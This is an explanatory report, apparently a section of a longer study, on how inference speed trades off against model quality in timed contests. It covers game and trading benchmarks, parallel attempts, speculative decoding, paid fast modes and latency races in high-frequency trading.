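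### Small models against larger ones

The benchmarks above test each model against a changing environment, while *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets models against each other. It uses versions of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion weights and varies the number of bits that store each weight. With fewer bits, there is less data to read for every token, so the model answers sooner. Going from 16 bits to 8 barely reduces quality, but going to 4 often reduces it severely. The paper's method, FPX, measures how much each layer's output changes at 4 bits and compresses only the layers that change least, which lets the researchers trade quality for speed in small steps.

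In one contest, each pair of models fought 40 matches in the video game Street Fighter. The table shows the six highest-rated versions, from fastest to slowest.

| Model | Rating | Latency in milliseconds | Average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −1.25 | 142 | 8 |
| 3B, FPX | 5.99 | 195 | 6.8 |
| 3B | 2.19 | 222 | 8 |
| 3B | 0.25 | 349 | 16 |
| 7B, FPX | 2.33 | 354 | 7.2 |
| 7B | −0.44 | 394 | 8 |

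The tuned 3B model beat every 7B version. At 8 bits, the ordinary 3B model also beat its 7B counterpart, though not the tuned 7B. The 1.5B model was the fastest but did worst of the six. It made poorer choices, and its extra speed didn't help because the game accepts only about one action every 200 milliseconds.

The ratings that Kang and colleagues call Elo cannot be on the usual chess scale. The tuned 3B model won 80 per cent of its matches against its 16-bit version, which would correspond to a lead of about 240 points in chess, but its lead here is less than 6 points. The researchers also added worked examples to the prompts of models below 7B, so part of the 3B model's advantage over the 7B model may come from better instructions.

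Comparing versions of the same size of model isolates the effect of speed better. At 8 bits, the 3B model makes nearly the same decisions as at 16 bits but takes 222 milliseconds instead of 349, and it won 72.5 per cent of the matches between the two. Compressing it further cut the time to 200 milliseconds and raised the win rate to 80 per cent, a difference of only three matches. At 178 milliseconds, compression had made the model's decisions much worse, and it won 12.5 per cent.

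Kang and colleagues' other contest, HFTBench, simulates stock trading, and the larger model won it. The simulation replays second-by-second prices for Nvidia and Amazon from 5 August 2024. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds 2 per cent, each model decides whether to trade, and the simulator gives faster models better prices. At 8 bits, the 14B model took 801 milliseconds and gained 23 per cent in the day, while the 7B model took 394 milliseconds and lost 13 per cent. Despite answering sooner, the smaller model often missed profitable patterns or made bad trades. The 14B model earned more as its latency fell, until its decisions worsened. Its gain rose from 17 per cent at 1,302 milliseconds to 27 per cent at 713, then fell to 13 per cent when FPX cut the latency to 623.

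These results are weak evidence of how the two models would perform in a real market. They come from two stocks on one day, and the researchers reported each model's result at the FPX setting that did best on that same day. They also assumed that the price advantage shrinks linearly as a model takes longer. According to the paper's appendix, other traders close such price gaps within milliseconds, so 713 and 394 milliseconds might both be too slow on a real exchange. The stronger 14B model also ran on several GPUs, while the others ran on one.

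The two contests show that the best balance between speed and strength differs between tasks, even within the same family of models. The 3B model won against the slower but stronger 7B, while the 14B model gained despite being slower than the smaller models. Both contests compare models of different sizes that each give a brief answer, so neither tests whether a small model could match a large one by reasoning for longer.

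### Thinking and acting at the same time

A system with enough chips can run two models side by side, one to answer quickly and one to plan at length. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in three games, together called the Real-Time Reasoning Gym. In Freeway the player crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it eats apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it makes soup with a partner who acts independently. The game advances one step after a fixed number of tokens, from 32,000 in the easiest setting to 4,000 in the hardest. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

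A reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose a new action at every step. A planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, and carried out a plan of several moves once it had finished reasoning. The researchers' own agent, AgileThinker, combined the two. Its planner reasoned without interruption. Towards the end of each step, its reactive model read the latest state and whatever the planner had written so far, then picked a move.

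At medium difficulty, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 (out of 1) as the time per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent scored 0.39 throughout, since it always finished in time. But with 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 in the easy games to 0.15 in the hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

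Wen and colleagues write that their agent consistently outperforms the reactive and planning agents as difficulty and time pressure rise, but their full tables contain exceptions. The reactive agent did better in the easy versions of Freeway and Snake, and in medium Snake at the tightest time setting. With a newer DeepSeek model at that setting, the reactive agent also narrowly won hard Freeway and hard Overcooked. The planning agent did better in Freeway and Snake when each step lasted 32,000 tokens. Running two models helps between these extremes, where a full plan takes too long and a quick decision is too shallow.

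These games also move very slowly, so the Gym's results apply to decisions made over minutes. In a real-time check with six-minute steps, AgileThinker scored 0.88 in Freeway, against 0.24 for the reactive agent and 0.12 for the planner, and it led in the other two games. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token in that check. At that rate, even the tightest setting gives the agent about three minutes per step, whereas the main token clock in *Realtime-Bench* allows 64 tokens between screenshots.

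Some of AgileThinker's advantage could come from the extra computing capacity it uses by running two models at once. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested it with the two threads sharing a limited throughput. Scores fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, but rose slightly in Snake, from 0.54 to 0.58. The Freeway and Overcooked scores were still well above those of the single agents, so dividing the work between two threads has value beyond the added capacity.

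### Learning when to stop

A drop in score between a paused and a running game shows that delay hurts performance, but not whether the remedy is faster hardware or less reasoning. Simply cutting the reasoning short works badly. When Wen and colleagues forced DeepSeek-R1 to answer within a fixed token limit, its average score was 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the model that doesn't reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 usually produced a sensible move only if it finished reasoning before reaching the limit.

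In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a model to manage its own time. They started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion weights, and had it play versions of Snake and Frogger many times, using reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour that earned reward. In testing, the game moved on after every 400, 200, 100 or 50 tokens the model generated. At 80 tokens a second, that is between 5 and about 0.6 seconds.

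During training, the model plays games that keep running while it reasons. It receives each new game state as soon as it occurs, even in the middle of its reasoning, instead of only after it has acted. The interval between the game's moves shrinks gradually from 1,600 tokens to the target. For a target of 50 tokens, each of the 16 stages shortens the interval by about a fifth.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model in games that pause until it answers. At the fastest tempo, this agent lost at least 97 per cent of its reward on every type of task. As the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50, the agent trained against the clock lost 18 per cent on familiar tasks and 31 per cent on a task it had not seen in training. Another agent, trained with a fixed cap on its reasoning so that it always answered in time, lost 43 per cent on familiar tasks and 54 per cent on the new one.

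The way these agents lost explains the difference. In the new Frogger task, the frog had to cross the road and return. With 50 tokens between moves, the agent trained in games that pause lost every game because a car hit it while it was still reasoning. It made no errors of logic. The capped agent was never late, but it moved into danger in 76 per cent of games. The agent trained against the clock was too slow in 19 per cent of games, chose wrongly in 12 per cent and won the remaining 69 per cent.

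This study measures time in tokens, and all the agents began as the same model, so none had a speed advantage. In this task, learning to use the time helped more than an eightfold increase in decoding speed would have. A chip eight times as fast would let an agent write 400 tokens in an interval that had allowed 50. With 400 tokens, the agent trained in waiting games won 49 per cent of the round trips, while the other agent won 69 per cent with 50.

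Part of that gain comes from fresher information rather than from knowing when to stop. On the familiar Snake tasks with 200 tokens between moves, practice in games that do not pause raised the reward from 0.16 to 0.56, and showing the agent new states while it reasoned then raised it to 0.94. With 50 tokens between moves, showing new states added only 0.05, while the gradual schedule added 0.25. On the unfamiliar task at that tempo, the schedule raised the reward only from 0.57 to 0.60.

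Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in simple games with a few possible moves, and their method requires control over the speed of the practice environment, which is impossible in the physical world. It is uncertain how much a frontier model would gain. *Realtime-Bench* suggests there is room for improvement, since overlong reasoning was the main cause of nearly a fifth of the classified failures. Better timing would not have fixed every failure in the larger study, because many tasks remained unsolved even with the clock stopped. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of fast decision programs in a game and a simulated conveyor, found that lateness and poorer choices reduced performance by about the same amount on one of its computers. It recommends reporting the two effects separately, since a test that pauses can rank a slow, careful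 agent above a fast one that would do better in real time.

### Reasoning before the contest starts

Slow reasoning causes no delay in a contest if it happens beforehand. Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol, which had done badly in their games that did not pause, as a teacher for Jev. Between games, GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's mistakes, tried alternatives in paused or slowed copies of the game and wrote short instructions, for example that Mario must release the jump button before jumping again. Jev then played with these instructions and no further help. The researchers kept a new set of instructions only if it improved the score on separate practice tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average score had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six games. The same instructions also raised the average scores of three other models.

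A model can also write a program that acts for it. When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed GPT-6 Astra to run code in their live games, its success rate rose from 9 to 31 per cent. On the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key by matching images and clicked it within 200 milliseconds, much faster than Astra could have responded itself. *Program Distillation* (2026) argues that the trade-off between speed and quality is not fundamental, because a model's abilities can be transferred to fast programs that run without it.

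For a side with a weaker model and many chips, this is a better use of the chips than longer reasoning during the contest if the side can foresee the situation, has somewhere to practise, and can fit the skill into a program. Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write code to play their games. In Freeway, where a short program can search all the possible crossings, the code scored 0.94 with the longest steps. In Snake, where the generated programs looked only a few moves ahead, it never scored more than 0.23.

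## Parallel copies, faster chips and paid fast modes

A side with plenty of chips can recover some of the time that longer reasoning takes. It can run many attempts at once, pay for faster decoding, do part of the thinking before the contest starts, or divide the job among several agents.

### Many attempts at once

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, measured how many seconds parallel attempts took, whereas earlier studies had mostly counted tokens. They gave the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark to s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. In one setup, the model wrote a single chain of reasoning, and the researchers varied its length from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. In the other, it wrote many chains of equal length in parallel, and the researchers took the most common answer.

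The single chain needed about 2,500 tokens to get 83.3 per cent of the problems right. Voting needed about 21,600, nearly nine times as many, but the single chain took 1.6 times as long. The hardware produced roughly 16 times as many tokens a second with many chains in progress.

Going from 1 chain to 16 raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points and took almost no extra time. Going from 16 to 64 raised accuracy only slightly more, and the key-value cache made each step take a little longer. The weights of such a model take up 64 gigabytes, and each chain's cache reaches 0.25 gigabytes after 1,024 tokens. At that length, 16 chains add 4 gigabytes to the data read at each step, and 64 chains add 16. If the 64 chains grew to 8,192 tokens, their caches would take up 128 gigabytes, twice as much as the weights.

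The paper's main results table shows smaller gains from extra chains, about 3 to 4 points at each chain length. Even so, several chains of 2,048 tokens scored 86.2 per cent in 159 seconds, while one chain of 8,192 tokens scored 85.4 per cent in 420 seconds.

These parallel attempts add little delay only when the chip has idle arithmetic units. Wang and colleagues expect their result to hold on personal computers and workstations, but not on a large server handling hundreds or thousands of requests at a time, because those requests already keep the arithmetic units busy. A side that owns its chips can reserve capacity for extra attempts, while for a side that rents from a busy vendor, extra attempts may slow everything down.

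Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, saved more time by shortening every attempt. Their method, NoThinking, inserts a sentence at the start of a model's answer stating that the model has finished thinking. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which normally reasons at length, then wrote out its solution directly, using between a fifth and a half of the usual tokens.

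On two theorem-proving benchmarks, a batch of these short attempts did as well as one full-length attempt, with a seventh of the latency and a quarter of the total tokens. On Olympiad-level mathematics problems, the short attempts scored 55.8 per cent with a ninth of the latency of full reasoning, which scored 54.1 per cent. Ma and colleagues define latency as the number of tokens in the longest attempt, so their figures omit queueing and any slowdown from running the attempts together.

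### Choosing among the attempts

The theorem results relied on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so a single correct attempt is enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If its attempts were independent, a model that proves a theorem one time in twenty would prove it 99.4 per cent of the time with 100 parallel attempts, in about the time of one attempt and one check. In practice, attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes, so the real figure is lower.

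Without a checker, a system can choose the most common answer by majority vote, but this works only if that answer is right. If 30 per cent of attempts reach the right answer and 40 per cent make the same mistake, running more attempts makes the vote more likely to select the mistake. The table shows how much accuracy Ma and colleagues lost when choosing among answers in three American mathematics competitions. The figures are percentages of problems solved with NoThinking.

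| Competition | At least one attempt right | Majority vote | Most confident attempt | Vote weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.3 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 95.0 | 77.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 |

For 20 per cent of the AIME 2025 problems, the model produced the right answer but the vote did not select it. Voting is even harder for computer programs because two correct programs rarely have the same text, so the researchers had to take the attempt with the highest confidence instead. NoThinking did comparatively badly on programming and saved few tokens there.

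A checker that makes mistakes is much less useful, especially to a weak model. Suppose it passes every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The first answer to pass is then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

With p at 5 per cent, this is 84 per cent when f is 1 per cent and 34 per cent when f is 10 per cent. A model that is right half the time would still reach 91 per cent with the worse checker. A side that relies on many attempts from a weak model therefore needs a better checker than its opponent does, and the checker has to be quick.

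### Faster decoding

When each step of a problem depends on the one before, the weaker side needs a long chain of reasoning and has to produce it faster. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a large model check a small model's draft, using the same idle arithmetic units that parallel attempts use. The large model always accepts a drafted token if it assigns the token at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it samples a replacement from probabilities adjusted so that the output keeps the large model's own distribution. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token.

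If each drafted token passes with probability α and the draft has γ tokens, a round produces on average

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ

tokens. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight model to draft for s1.1-32B, with an acceptance rate of 0.83. A draft of five tokens then yields about 4 tokens a round. The round takes one pass of the large model and five of the small one, each roughly 22 per cent as long because there are fewer weights to read. That makes 4 tokens in the time of 2.1 large passes, a speed-up of 1.9. The measured speed-up was 1.7.

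Longer drafts soon stop helping. A draft of 20 tokens would yield only 5.8 tokens in the time the large model takes to run 5.4 passes, because the large model would usually reject a token early in the draft. In the tests with another model, QwQ-32B, speed also rose and then fell as drafts got longer, peaking at 1.64 times the normal speed.

Speculative decoding and parallel attempts can work together if the hardware has enough spare computing capacity for both. In Wang and colleagues' best combination, s1.1-32B scored 82.3 per cent in 57 seconds, while a single chain of the same length with neither method scored 75.0 per cent in 96 seconds. With too many chains and too long a draft, the model sometimes ran slower than it did without either method.

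Storing the weights with fewer bits also speeds up decoding. For the 70-billion-weight model on an A100 chip described earlier, going from 16 bits to 8 would raise the speed from 14 tokens a second to at most 29, and going to 4 would raise it to at most 57. The Street Fighter experiments showed that going down to 4 bits can badly damage a model's decisions.

A more expensive remedy is a chip that moves data faster. Cerebras, an American company, makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol*, this puts arithmetic, memory and bandwidth on one piece of silicon, so data has less far to travel.

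### Speeds and prices in late 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced Ultrafast mode, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), Sol generates up to 750 tokens a second in this mode, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. In a post for Cerebras, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, Er (2026) used measurements by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to compare Sol with Anthropic's models. Sol in Ultrafast mode was 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in its own fast mode, which would put those two at about 68 and 150 tokens a second.

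Ordinary chips can also run a large model quickly. On 1 October, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) announced an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra that runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips at up to 8 times the standard speed. All these speeds are maximums given by the sellers. Diario TI noted that OpenAI had not explained how to calculate the share of requests that reach the top speed.

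OpenAI and Anthropic also sell a cheaper fast mode, with up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price. Vercel, which routes its customers' requests to many vendors' models, recorded a median of 84 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra in fast mode and a wait of 1.1 seconds for the first token. If 84 tokens a second was 2.5 times the standard speed, the standard speed was about 34 tokens a second and Ultrafast mode would reach about 270.

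Customers of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, can choose how long they are willing to wait. The prices below are per million output tokens and come from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*.

| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| In the background, within 8 hours | $24 |
| In the background, within 2 hours | $28 |
| Standard | $40 |
| Fast | $80 |
| Ultrafast | $120, rising to $240 in March 2027 |

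A chain of 60,000 tokens costs $2.40 at the standard rate and $7.20 in Ultrafast mode, a negligible expense for a side with only a few decisions to make. Prices for speed have also come down. When Anthropic introduced its first fast mode in February 2026, for Opus 4.6, Willison (2026) noted that customers paid six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed.

By a rough estimate from Ord's and Erdil's rules, a model trained with a tenth of the compute takes about 15 times as long to reach the same result. A service 14 times faster would nearly cancel that delay, provided the side with the stronger model stayed at standard speed and the weaker model had not reached a plateau.

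Faster decoding doesn't shorten the other parts of the delay. According to *Fast mode*, Anthropic's guide for developers, the benefit is mainly in output speed, not in the wait for the first token. With a prompt of 500,000 tokens, Epoch AI's fitted curve for Claude Opus 5 gives a wait of about 12 seconds. If the model then writes 2,000 tokens at 60 a second, the writing takes 33 seconds. A fast mode at 150 a second cuts the writing to 13 seconds, but the total falls only from 46 seconds to 26, a speedup of 1.8 times. The speedup is similar for the earlier 40-step task, where decoding 14 times as fast would cut the total from 530 seconds to 298.

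### Work done before the contest

A side with many chips can prepare for a contest by having its model reason through the situations it expects and storing the resulting plans. During the contest, it only has to recognise the situation and look up the plan. Chess players do the same when they analyse and memorise openings before a game so that they can reply at once.

Preparing plans is cheap for a few moves ahead, but the number of situations grows exponentially with each further turn. If an opponent has ten possible moves at each turn, three turns lead to 1,000 situations and six lead to a million. With 60,000 tokens of reasoning for each situation, at the price for background work on GPT-6.2 Astra, 1,000 plans cost about $1,440 and a million cost about $1.4 million. Planning for nine turns would cost about $1.4 billion. An opponent who suspects that such plans exist can also deliberately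 choose an unusual move, and the side that prepared them then has to reason from the beginning while the clock runs.

Vendors already sell a simpler kind of preparation called prompt caching. The vendor stores the model's processed version of a long text, such as a description of a network or a set of rules, so a later request needs to process only the new text. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for cached input to GPT-6.2 Astra and $8 for fresh input, and customers can pay to store the text for 30 minutes or 12 hours. A side that has cached its background material should avoid most of the 12-second wait in the example above.

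Distillation prepares a skill in advance, rather than a single answer as a stored plan does. Developers have a slow, capable model solve many problems, then train a smaller or quicker model on its output. For example, the model in the NoThinking experiments is Qwen-32B trained further on text from DeepSeek-R1, a widely used reasoning model. It still reasons at length by default, so this training alone does not shorten its reasoning.

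But some of the skill seems to remain when the chain is removed. Ma and colleagues compared the distilled model with Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but no special training in structured reasoning. Even with its thinking switched off, the distilled model did clearly better on theorem proving, the two AIME competitions and programming. On AMC 2023 and the Olympiad problems, the ordinary model did as well when both had many attempts. The two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. But it suggests that a side can do slow reasoning in advance and get some of the benefit in quick answers.

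A distilled model is still limited to the kinds of problem it was trained on, much like the scripts and written instructions in the live-game experiments.

### One task among many agents

A side can also divide a job among copies of a model instead of having each copy attempt the whole job. In November 2026, TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reported Anthropic's claim that more than 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2 had written, tested and reviewed a prototype operating system in eight days. The article gives no time for a smaller team of agents, so the speed-up from dividing the work is unknown.

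The possible gain depends on how much of the job the copies can share. Let T be the time one agent needs alone, s the fraction of the work that has to happen in order, and n the number of copies. Then

time with n copies = s·T + (1 − s)·T / n

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same, so the job can never run more than 1/s times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl.

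One agent writing 100 tokens a second needs 600 seconds for a job of 60,000 tokens. If 80 per cent of the work can be split among parallel copies, the other 20 per cent still takes 120 seconds however many copies there are. Ten copies finish in 168 seconds and 100 copies in about 125, and a million copies would save less than five seconds more.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it leaves out the time needed to hand out the work. Suppose a coordinating agent writes 50 tokens of instructions to each copy, which takes half a second per copy. With n copies, the total time is then 120 + 480/n + n/2 seconds. It falls to a minimum of 151 seconds with about 31 copies, then rises to 175 seconds with 100. The copies also need time to report back, and one of them needs time to reconcile their results.

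Faster decoding has no such floor because it also speeds up the sequential part. At 750 tokens a second, a single agent would finish the job in 80 seconds, sooner than any number of copies at 100 tokens a second. A hundred copies at the faster speed would need about 17 seconds, ignoring the time taken to hand out the work. A side with money to spend would therefore do well to buy faster decoding before more copies.

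Even a small sequential part limits the speedup from using many agents. If 1 per cent of the work on the operating system had to be done in order, 1,000 agents would be at most 91 times as fast as one. In eight days, they would do about two years of a single agent's work, compared with nearly 22 years' worth if all the work could be split among them.

### When the stronger side buys speed too

The stronger side can also use parallel copies, faster chips and paid fast modes. If it pays for the same fast mode and runs as many copies as the weaker side, it keeps its lead in quality, and the ratio of the two sides' decision times stays about the same. For example, if the weaker side needs 150 seconds for a decision and the stronger one needs 10, making both ten times as fast reduces these times to 15 seconds and 1 second, so the stronger side still acts first in a race.

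When delay matters in other ways, an equal speed-up helps the slower side more. Before the speed-up, the weaker side missed a 60-second deadline that both sides now meet. If information loses 1 per cent of its remaining value each second, the speed-up raises the share of value kept by the weaker side's decision from 22 to 86 per cent, and by the stronger side's from 90 to 99 per cent. The stronger side can match every speed-up the weaker side buys and still lose most of the benefit of being faster, though its decisions may remain better.

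A contestant may be unable to match a rival's purchase of faster inference, because fast capacity is scarce. OpenAI opened the Ultrafast mode of GPT-5.6 Sol only to selected customers and promised wider access "as capacity grows". OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras for 750 megawatts of computing capacity runs in stages until 2028. Anthropic has a waiting list for the fast mode of Claude Opus 5, and its system rejects fast-mode requests when capacity runs out.

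Customers cannot always increase their use of a fast mode suddenly, either. OpenAI's *Fast mode*, another guide for developers, advises anyone who sends a million input tokens a minute to add no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes, because the system may otherwise handle some requests at standard speed. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half, which is a long time in a sudden confrontation. OpenAI also does not guarantee latency for GPT-6 Astra in fast mode.

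Scarce capacity normally hurts the weaker side more, though, because that side needs much more of it. By the same rough estimate that gave a 15-fold delay, the weaker side needs about 27 times as many tokens for each decision. Scarcity helps the weaker side only if it has fast chips and the stronger side does not, or if the stronger side's chips are busy with paying customers.

The size of the stronger model is a more lasting obstacle. Under Erdil's square-root rule, a dense model with nine times as many weights takes at least three times as long to generate each token, however many chips its owner adds. A fast mode may also come later for a more expensive model. Anthropic offered one in February 2026 for Opus, then its leading model. The Fable line, released later that year at a higher price, had none until 9 November, according to claudefa.st, an independent guide to Anthropic's products.

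Such gaps can close quickly. OpenAI had an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra within about a month of the model's release. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's new models write up to 30 per cent faster than the versions they replaced, even without fast mode. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, an improvement that a weaker side cannot get by buying chips.

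With parallel chains and speculative decoding, Wang and colleagues' 3-billion-weight model solved 72.4 per cent of the MATH-500 problems within 10 seconds. Their 32-billion-weight model, writing one plain chain, solved 75.0 per cent but took 96 seconds, about ten times as long. With parallel chains and speculative decoding, the large model solved 82.3 per cent, but it still needed 57 seconds at the shortest chain length in the study. Only the small model can therefore meet a 10-second deadline, but the large model is more likely to be right if a minute is available.

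## High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell securities within fractions of a second, often in response to a price change that all their rivals can also see. The first firm to act usually takes the whole profit, which makes this one of the closest real contests to a pure race.

### How the first message takes the profit

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, which lists the prices and quantities at which traders offer to buy or sell a security. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is 499 pence and the best offer to sell is 501. The two-pence difference is the spread. Market makers are firms that post offers on both sides and earn the spread by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

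An offer goes stale when the share's value changes before the market maker withdraws it. If stock index futures jump, a share offered at 501 pence may suddenly be worth 506. The market maker then sends a message to cancel its offer, while other firms send messages to buy. Traders call it sniping when a buyer's message arrives first. That firm gains 5 pence a share at the market maker's expense, and the other buyers get nothing.

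The market maker usually loses even if it is as fast as its rivals, as Budish (2023) explains in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*. When N equally fast firms react to the same news, one of them owns the stale offer and the other N − 1 try to snipe it. Chance decides whose message the exchange handles first, so the market maker loses with probability (N − 1)/N, or five times in six if there are six firms. To cover these losses, market makers charge everyone a wider spread. In Budish's model, the spread s settles where

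λ_invest · s/2 = λ_jump · Pr(J > s/2) · E(J − s/2 | J > s/2)

Here λ_invest is the rate at which ordinary investors arrive, each paying half the spread, λ_jump is the rate at which the security's value jumps, and J is the size of a jump. The left side is what investors pay, and the right side is what sniping is worth. For example, if nine investors trade for every jump and each jump is 10 pence, half the spread is 1 penny, because nine payments of 1 penny cover one loss of 9 pence (the jump minus half the spread). Investors pay this although nobody in the model has private information, and the trading firms spend all of it on speed.

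### Gaps between linked prices

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) compares a futures contract traded in Chicago with a fund traded in New York. Both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. Their prices move together almost perfectly from minute to minute but are almost unrelated over a single millisecond, because each security has its own order book and one price has to move first. A firm that sees the futures rise can buy the fund before the fund's price follows.

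These price gaps appeared about a thousand times a day and were worth some $75 million a year, or roughly $300 each. Their median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per gap stayed about the same (summarised in Romero 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). Competition normally reduces easy profits, but here it only reduced the time firms had to take them.

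Firms paid heavily for small gains in speed. In 2010 a new $300 million cable, laid in a nearly straight line between Chicago and New York, cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. According to Romero, some firms reportedly paid $300,000 a month to use it. Microwave links made the cable obsolete within a few years.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data records trades and offers but not the messages that arrived too late, so researchers could not see who had lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained the failed messages as well. Their data covers the shares of 350 large British companies on the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contains about 2.2 billion messages. A single clock timestamped each message at the outer edge of the exchange's network, after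 which a trading firm can no longer speed it up.

The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price and on the same side, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to respond to a message, and the fastest traders needed another 29 to react. For each race, the researchers used the sum of these two times as the maximum gap between messages, capped at 500 microseconds.

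The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two messages that could belong to a race would have come within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day, so very few of the races were coincidences.

The winner's most common margin over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, with a median of 46 and a mean of 79. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's system. For an average FTSE 100 share, the races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22 per cent of the value traded.

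The average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in around a fifth of races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. With other definitions of a race, the worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. It is based on nine weeks of data from one exchange, but it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where similar races take place.

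Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, and the first loser was one of the same six in 87 per cent. A firm in this group that is slightly slower on one occasion loses one race, while firms outside the group seldom win.

### What fits inside a race

At 1,000 tokens a second, a language model takes one millisecond to write a token. That is 100 to 200 times the most common winning margin in London, 22 times the median and 13 times the mean. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol runs at up to 750 tokens a second, so it needs at least 1.3 milliseconds per token. GPT-6 Astra in fast mode takes a median of 1.1 seconds to produce its first token, nearly 14,000 times the mean margin. The most profitable model in HFTBench, the simulated market described earlier, took 713 milliseconds to decide. The London data is from 2015, and by 2021, according to Aquilina and colleagues, firms were measuring some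 speed advantages in nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

As the gaps between Chicago and New York shortened, the race to exploit them became too fast for a language model. At 750 tokens a second, with no other delay, a model could have written about 73 tokens during the median gap in 2005 and five in 2011.

The limit applies to large models of any kind, because a chip needs time to read the weights. In 10 microseconds, the A100 chip from the earlier example can read 20 megabytes, enough for one pass through a network with 10 million weights. The model in that example has 70 billion, or 7,000 times as many. Distance adds delay too, since a signal in glass fibre needs about a millisecond to travel to a data centre 100 kilometres away and back. Trading firms therefore pay to keep their machines inside the exchange's buildings and build their trading rules directly into circuits. A small neural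 network could also work at this speed if its weights fit on the chip.

Reasoning would add little to these decisions even if it took no time, because a circuit can identify a share worth 506 pence as underpriced at 501 by comparing the two numbers. The chance to trade first also disappears within microseconds. Neither a stronger model nor a weaker one with more chips has an advantage over the circuit here.

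Large models can still decide in advance what the circuit should do. The London market is open for 8.5 hours a day, leaving 15.5 hours before the next opening. At 80 tokens a second, one chain of reasoning could reach about 4.5 million tokens in that time. If the stronger side's model needs an hour to improve a trading program and the weaker side's takes 15 times as long, both finish before trading starts. The extra reasoning time doesn't slow the weaker side's trades, but that side pays for more computation, and its model may plateau before it finds the improvement.

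Some of the preparation can also be done in parallel. A set of 350 shares contains 61,075 pairs whose prices might be linked, and many copies of a model can each examine some of them. However, past prices are an imperfect check on the results. If one per cent of unrelated pairs appear linked by chance, the search produces about 600 false links, and a program that trades on them will lose money. A large model could instead train a small one by distillation, but the small one would learn any false links the large one had accepted.

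Plans made overnight can go out of date during the day. A large model could monitor the market and adjust the fast program or switch it off, much as the planner guided the quick model in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym. If the large model took 250 seconds to detect and correct an error, the fast program would face about four more races in each large company's stock during that time.

### When there is time to think

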